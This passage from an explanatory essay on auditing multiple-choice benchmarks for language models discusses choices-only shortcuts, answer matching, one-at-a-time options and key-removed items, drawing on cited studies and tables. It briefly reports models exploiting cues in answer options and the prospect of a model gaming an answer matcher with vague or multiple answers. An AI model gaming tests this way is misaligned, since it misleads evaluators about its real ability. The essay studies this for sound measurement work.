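| Qwen 235B | 97% → 68% | 26% | 62% |

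Each model had one simple prompt, and a loop that checked and revised the items might do better. False alarms probably also inflate the number of new faults.

### Competition among distractors

Instead of counting how many test-takers choose each distractor, Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, use the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. They set aside the option the model chose, rescale the probabilities of the other *k* − 1 options so that they add up to 1, and calculate:

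*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* / log₂(*k* − 1)

This normalised residual entropy, *H*, is 1 if the remaining options are equally likely and close to 0 if one of them has nearly all of the remaining probability. Suppose a model gives its chosen option 70%. If the other three have 10% each, *H* is 1. If they have 28%, 1% and 1%, *H* is about 0.27, which suggests that only one of them is a plausible alternative.

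The measure resembles the effective size of a lineup, but it leaves out the total probability of the other options. A model that gives its choice 99.7% and the others 0.1% each also produces an *H* of 1, though none of the others came close to being chosen. That may be why ARC, the easiest of the four benchmarks that Song and Park tested, had the highest average *H*.

A more serious problem is that models barely agree on which items have strong competition. If *H* measured a property of the distractors, their rankings should be roughly similar. Song and Park ranked 1,000 items from each benchmark by *H* for each of six models, and the average correlation between two models ranged from −0.01 on ARC to 0.09 on CommonsenseQA. They therefore use *H* only to describe whole benchmarks. A designer shouldn't replace a distractor because one model gave it a low probability.

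Their second test replaces all the distractors with city names such as Paris, Seoul and Tokyo. Any model should then find the key, and accuracy on the four benchmarks rose to between 98.5% and 99.7%. The researchers reviewed 30 of the items that models still got wrong and attributed 21 of the errors to the method. For example, when an item asks which option is *not* part of an atom, Paris is as good an answer as the key, "isotope". Another item asks where people went to try blowfish, and Tokyo fits at least as well as the key, "fish market".

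The other nine seemed to have real faults, including three wrong answer keys. In one, a spreadsheet had changed the correct probability of rolling a three from 1/6 to the date "6-Jan".

This test finds faulty answer keys and questions, not leaks, and it misses most of them. Experts had already checked 373 of the MMLU items and found nine faulty. The city names identified two of the nine, with no false alarms. Adding a language model's judgments raised the total to four but also produced seven false alarms.

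### An order for the checks

These results support the following sequence. A program can do most of the second and third steps alone, but the other steps need people who either know the right answer or don't know the subject.

1. An expert answers each question without seeing which option is the key, and confirms that every distractor is wrong. Replacing the distractors with unrelated words beforehand can show which items to examine first, but an item that passes still needs the expert.
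2. A program compares keys with distractors across the whole benchmark on length, negation, hedging, units and words shared with the stem. A person then decides which differences belong to the subject, as "no" does in many questions about misconceptions.
3. The designers train a classifier on the options alone and score it on items it has not trained on. They also prompt several strong models from different companies, with the options in shuffled order, and set aside one more strong model for the final check.
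4. People who don't know the subject answer a sample of complete items, as mock witnesses do. If the items come with images, video or a passage of text, a model can do this with that material hidden.
5. A person reads the items that were easiest to guess, identifies the cue, and changes the way the designers produce distractors for every item. Deleting only the flagged items would leave the same cue in others, where a stronger model may find it.
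6. An expert checks every changed item for a second correct answer. The designers then repeat steps 2 to 4, add the model they set aside, and publish the highest score that any guesser achieved.

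## Whether leaking options change what a benchmark score means

A classifier can pick the key for 39% of MMLU's items without seeing the questions, so the options must contain information about the key. But models may not use this information when they can read the question. A witness who remembers the culprit's face may identify him from memory, even in a lineup so biased that someone who had never seen him could pick him out. Similarly, a model that has learned that insulin lowers blood glucose may answer from that fact, without using the clue that insulin is the odd one out among the options.

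Models respond to some cues when the question is visible. When Zhao and colleagues added extra detail to the correct option, every model they tested picked it more often. But the researchers added that cue themselves, and there is less agreement on whether the cues already present in benchmarks raise scores enough to mislead anyone.

### Rankings without the cues

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models' rankings depend on cues in the options. They collected pairs of questions that share the same two options, where each option is the correct answer to one of the questions. A model that ignores the questions would not average above 50% on such a set, because the option that is right for one question is wrong for the other.

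The pairs came from 7,611 existing science and commonsense questions. For example, if one question has the key "rain" and the distractor "the sun", and another has the key "the sun" and the distractor "rainfall", then "rain" and "the sun" are plausible options for both. A program searched for such matches and found 820 usable questions.

Twelve models of the time, including LLaMA-2 and Mixtral, answered the original questions and the paired ones. No model fell far in rank on the paired questions, as one that owed its rank to the cues would have. The researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It was 0.88 when the prompt contained five solved examples and 0.91 when it contained ten. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so only about four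 pairs changed order with five examples and three with ten.

This is good evidence about how those models rank but weak evidence about their scores, because the cues could have raised the scores without changing the ranking. The cues could have helped the best models most, since the models that ranked highest when shown the question also tended to do better when shown only the options.

For *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues ranked ten newer models on 12 benchmarks, then removed the items with shortcuts and ranked them again. The order didn't change, even among the top four, whose scores were within two percentage points of each other. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 87.7%. Removing items with two or more writing faults moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. These changes were larger than those from removing the same number of items at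 random.

However, *BenchMarker* doesn't count an item as having a shortcut if the models can also guess its question from the options. This exempted most of TruthfulQA, so the ranking test removed only some of the items that models can answer without seeing the question.

Models scored slightly lower on the flagged items than on the rest, averaging 73% against 77% across the 12 benchmarks, whereas exploiting the shortcuts should have raised their scores on the flagged items. However, the flagged items are ones whose questions the models could not guess, and those questions may be unusual or badly worded, which would make the items harder. On SuperGPQA, models scored higher on the flagged items, at 53% against 47% on the rest.

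### What models do with the options alone

*BenchMarker* leaves out items whose question the models can guess from the options, because a model that works out the question and then answers it is using knowledge of the subject. The evidence that models do this comes mainly from the study in which Balepur and colleagues gave twelve models, including GPT-5, only the options. They read 180 explanations that three of the models wrote while choosing an answer, and sorted them by strategy. In some, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or described what several options had in common. In others, they tried to guess the missing question. In a few, they relied on shallow cues, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Shallow cues were more common when the model chose wrongly.

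When a model guessed the question from the options and then chose the correct answer, its guess matched the original question's meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a distractor, the figures were 9% and 13%. Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly without seeing the question does not always indicate a flaw in the benchmark or the model.

The contrast between 83% and 9% does not show whether the model inferred the question first or chose the option first, because it would appear either way. Suppose the model picks the odd one out and then makes up a question to fit it. If it picks the key, the made-up question has a fair chance of matching the original because both have the same answer, but if it picks a distractor, a match is almost impossible.

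The distinction between inferring the question and using a cue is also not sharp. In the version of the hormone item where insulin is the only option that lowers blood glucose, a model needs to know some physiology to notice the contrast that reveals the correct answer, so the item still tests some knowledge, though not quite what the question writer intended.

The explanations may also misrepresent how the models chose. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways. They found that models mostly kept the same answer when they had to explain it, that GPT-5 could identify the chosen option from the explanation more than 90% of the time, and that explanations mentioned cues the researchers had planted, such as duplicated options. The researchers treat the explanations as soft evidence, which seems right because a model could pass all three checks and still omit part of its reasoning.

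One result from the same study supports the more worried view. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered SuperGPQA without reasoning first, they did nearly as well with the question hidden as with it shown, so their scores with the question shown could come largely from the options. The gap between the two scores widened when the models reasoned before answering.

### What models gain from seeing the options

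A more direct approach is to give models the question in every condition and vary only when they see the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) did this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*. In one condition, a model saw the question and options before reasoning. In another, it saw only the question and wrote its own answer.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options first. Lucky guesses explain only part of this gain. A model that can answer 60% of four-option questions without seeing the options, and guesses blindly on the rest, would score 70%. If it scores 90%, Raman and colleagues call the other 20 points exploitation, which they found in nearly every model.

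A model might also work out an answer that isn't listed and choose the closest option. This explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

But some of what the researchers call exploitation is ordinary problem solving. Suppose a question asks for the real solution of *x*³ − 4*x* = 15, and 3 is among the options. A model that can't solve cubic equations can still substitute 3, get 27 − 12 = 15 and choose correctly. It has used algebra as well as the options, and better distractors would not have stopped it. When the researchers subtracted the score each model could achieve from the options alone, all but one of the models in that comparison still gained from seeing the options. Grading may also have widened the gap between multiple-choice and free-answer scores, because a program graded the free answers by fixed rules and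 could reject a correct answer in an unexpected form.

In the study, multiple-choice scores were still a good guide to free-answer performance if models finished reasoning before they saw the options and then gave only a letter. This change is easy to make for models that can answer with a single letter, but it works poorly for reasoning models, which start reasoning again when the options appear.

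### Choosing an answer and writing one

Chandak and colleagues object to multiple choice itself, because choosing an answer is easier than producing one. Someone who can judge whether any proposed answer is right can always find the correct option by checking each one. But test-takers may find it without being able to judge an answer on its own, because they already know that one of the options is right. People mostly use language models to write answers, so Chandak and colleagues think benchmarks should test that.

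They propose a method called answer matching:

1. The model under test sees the question without the options and writes an answer.
2. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the reference answer and the first model's answer.
3. The matcher decides whether the answer contains everything in the reference. It may use other words or be more specific, such as "Labrador" for "dog", and a number must be within 1%.

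The matcher doesn't need knowledge of the subject, because its input includes the correct answer. Grading without a reference answer is harder, because the model has to determine what is true.

To compare ways of scoring, the researchers used MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. The program's verdict on each free answer from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, served as the truth. They measured how well each method agreed with that verdict, problem by problem, using a statistic called Scott's π:

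π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of problems on which the two gradings agree, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If *m* is the average of the two success rates, *P*ₑ = *m*² + (1 − *m*)². As with Cohen's kappa, a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Raw agreement would be misleading, because if a model is right 70% of the time, a grader who marked every answer correct would agree with the truth 70% of the time.

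These invented results for 100 problems show how it works:

| | Free answer right | Free answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice right | 47 | 29 |
| Multiple choice wrong | 5 | 19 |

The gradings agree on 66 problems, so *P*ₒ is 0.66. The success rates are 52% and 76%, which average 64%, so *P*ₑ is 0.64² + 0.36², or 0.54. This gives a π of 0.26, the same value that Chandak and colleagues found for multiple choice. As in their results, about 85% of the disagreements are problems that the model got right only with the options.

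| Method | π |
|---|---|
| Choosing among all the options | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 grading without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |

Lucky guesses can't explain a π as low as 0.26. If the model in the example had guessed blindly on the 48 problems it couldn't solve, it would have gained 12 correct answers, and π would have been about 0.75.

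Still, the table overstates the advantage of answer matching. The matcher and the program grade the same written answer, so a π of 0.97 mainly shows that the matcher can recognise equivalent answers. The multiple-choice result comes from a separate attempt with a different prompt. If a model solves a problem on half of its attempts, two attempts will often disagree even when both are free answers. It would be fairer to compare the 0.26 with the agreement between two sets of free answers from the same model.

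The ranking of models also changed when Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options. They gave 17 models questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with and without options. Several models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, ranked higher without them. Some models with downloadable weights ranked lower, such as R1 Distill Llama 70B on MMLU-Pro and WizardLM 2 on GPQA-Diamond. The researchers suggest that the models that rose were trained mainly for chat. If so, the change in ranking had little to do with cues in the options.

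### Why both sides can be right

Balepur and Rudinger kept the multiple-choice format but removed any advantage from the cues, while Chandak and colleagues removed the options. These changes can affect a ranking quite differently.

Suppose model A can write the correct answer to 60% of a set of four-option questions, and can recognise it among the options for another 20%. Model B can write the answer to 65% and recognise it for another 10%. Both guess on the remaining questions, and are right a quarter of the time if the options are well matched and half the time if the options leak.

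| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers | 60% | 65% |
| Options without leaks | 85% | 81% |
| Options with leaks | 90% | 88% |

Removing the leaks lowers both scores but keeps A ahead, while removing the options altogether puts B ahead. The multiple-choice format is therefore a problem for anyone who wants to know which model writes better answers, and even perfect distractors would not fix it. Readers who accept multiple choice as a measure of recognition can trust that A ranks above B here, but they should still not read 90% as the share of questions that A can handle.

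Leaks change the ranking of models if some exploit them much more than others, which is most likely when a developer has trained a model on similar items. In the SugarCrepe study, for example, CLIP's large gain on the old items came mostly from learning to recognise edited captions. Neither Balepur and Rudinger nor *BenchMarker* trained models on the benchmark's own items before ranking them, so the stable rankings they found may not hold for models trained that way.

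### Asking for open answers

Answer matching doesn't require anyone to write distractors, because the model never sees any options. Testing the 17 models this way cost no more than using multiple choice, because the models wrote longer responses when they had options. They often solved the problem first, found that their answer wasn't listed, and then tried again or went through the options one by one. On questions with a single clear answer, recent matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

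The main drawback of removing the options is that many multiple-choice questions make no sense without them. For MMLU-Pro, Chandak and colleagues first had a model rate whether each of about 12,000 questions could stand alone, and about 5,500 passed. Human annotators then checked a sample of 800 of these and kept the 493 that were specific enough and had only one correct answer. Questions on law, psychology and history were removed most often, so the remaining set has a different mix of subjects from the original. The designer of a new benchmark can avoid this by writing more specific questions or listing several acceptable answers.

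A model could also exploit the matcher. Chandak and colleagues told the matcher to accept a response with extra possible answers as long as it covered the reference, so a model unsure whether the answer is Paris or Lyon might write both. They did not test such tactics, but *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) examines whether vague, verbose or multiple answers are more likely to pass. Until designers know how well matchers resist these tactics, they can follow Chandak and colleagues' suggestion to publish a multiple-choice score as well. A model that scores well only with the matcher would then be suspect.

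### Showing the options one at a time

Test-takers can spot most of the cues in a set of options only by comparing the options. Discrete-option multiple choice limits this comparison by showing the options one at a time on a computer, in random order, and asking whether each is correct. The item ends when the test-taker accepts an option or rejects the correct one. Always accepting the first of *k* options gives a 1/*k* chance of being right, and no other blind strategy does better.

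Willing (2013), in *Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice*, compares the format to a sequential lineup, in which a witness sees one person at a time and must decide about each before seeing the next. This is meant to stop witnesses from choosing whoever in the group looks most like the culprit. Willing notes that research on sequential lineups had given mixed results, and that an ordinary test item, unlike a lineup, always contains a "guilty suspect".

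To test whether the format makes cues less useful, Willing gave 181 psychology students 24 difficult questions. Each question had a version without cues and a version with one, such as a correct answer that was longer than the distractors or in the middle of a range of numbers. Cues raised scores in both formats, but considerably more when students saw all the options together.

Three further experiments used a published test from a German medical journal, which doctors could take to earn training credits. Eight of its ten items contained cues, and 83% of the nearly 24,000 doctors who took it answered every item correctly. Willing's participants again benefited less from the cues when they saw one option at a time. This was true of people with no medical training and of 106 medical students and doctors. Across all four experiments, this format reduced the time spent on the test by 21% to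 30%, because people usually didn't need to see every option.

The sequential format is less fair between items because their difficulty depends more on the order of the options. In an experiment with 4,490 people and eight questions about politics, items were harder the later the correct answer appeared, and harder if the most tempting distractor came before it. Both effects were small in the ordinary format and moderate in the sequential one. The sequential test was about as reliable and valid as the ordinary one, and participants preferred the ordinary format.

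With an AI model, researchers can avoid these order effects by showing each option in a separate conversation. In the MATH experiment, the model had to accept the key and reject every distractor to get credit. Its accuracy was about 50%, close to its roughly 52% with free answers. But π was only 0.43, so the model often got credit for different problems under the two methods.

Judging each option separately also requires more model calls, and it makes full credit harder to get as the number of options grows. A model that judges each option correctly 95% of the time, independently, would get full credit on 81% of four-option items but only 60% of ten-option ones. Separate judgments also don't remove cues that a reader can spot in a single option, such as an absolute term like "never" or the style of a particular language model.

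### Leaving out the correct option

Benchmark designers can build the equivalent of a target-absent lineup, one without the culprit, by removing the correct option and allowing "none of these" as an answer. A model that originally chose the correct option from knowledge should now answer "none of these", while one that chose the most plausible option will probably choose one of the remaining options.

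In early tests, models often picked a wrong option when the correct one had been removed. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) replaced the correct option with meaningless text and told GPT-4o that it could reply "no answer". It did so on about 60% of the questions and picked a wrong option on the rest. Song and Park replaced the correct option with "No Answer", which became the right choice. The average accuracy of three small models fell from 91.4% to 40.8% on ARC, and from 60.2% to 17.1% on MMLU, which is below the 25% expected from guessing.

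Newer models do better but still make many such errors. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the key from 1,118 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro and told models to abstain if no option was valid. A correct answer earned four points, a wrong answer lost one, and abstaining scored zero. The last column below covers only questions that a model had answered correctly every time when the key was present.

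| Model | Accuracy with the key | Abstained without the key | Picked a wrong option on questions it had solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 69.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash had nearly the same accuracy when the correct option was present, but Claude picked a wrong option about twice as often when it was removed. An ordinary benchmark would not reveal this difference. Claude might have solved the problem, failed to find its answer among the options and treated that answer as a mistake, so the errors don't show that it had relied on leaks.

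The instructions mattered more than the size of the penalty. When Kim and Jung mentioned the penalty but not the possibility that every option was wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate on questions it had solved rose from 9.1% to 31.2%. Changing the penalty to half a point or two points made little difference. Under the original scoring, a guess raises the expected score if it has more than a 20% chance of being right, so some wrong picks may have been reasonable guesses.

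Designers need to mix questions that have no key with ordinary ones. Kim and Jung tested them separately, so a model that always abstained would have had a perfect record on the questions without a key. Similarly, a witness who never identifies anyone would make no errors in a study that used only lineups without the culprit. Raman and colleagues mixed the two kinds by adding "no other option is correct" to every item and making it the key in one item out of *k*, so a model gains nothing by always choosing it. With the question hidden, reasoning models chose it 56% of the time on average, though it was right only 25% of the time, apparently because they suspected a trick. The change also reduced their advantage over other models at guessing from the options alone, from about 13 points to 5.

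A mistake in the distractors does more harm in this format. If a distractor is also correct, a model that picks it is penalized for a correct answer. Kim and Jung removed questions they suspected of having this flaw, and chose mathematics because its answers are relatively easy to verify. On 340 questions from a wider range of subjects, GPT-5-mini picked an option on 42% of the questions it had solved, compared with 13% in mathematics. Ambiguous options may explain some of that difference.

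Leaving out the correct answer doesn't reduce the need for plausible distractors either. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct choice from lists of options and added "none of the above". Models selected it for 93% to 100% of lists filled with random choices. When the lists contained the items' own distractors, the rate fell to between 79% and 88% on HotpotQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and to between 7% and 37% on questions about European human rights cases. Random options made it easy to see that the answer was missing, just as a witness can easily reject a target-absent lineup in which nobody fits the description.
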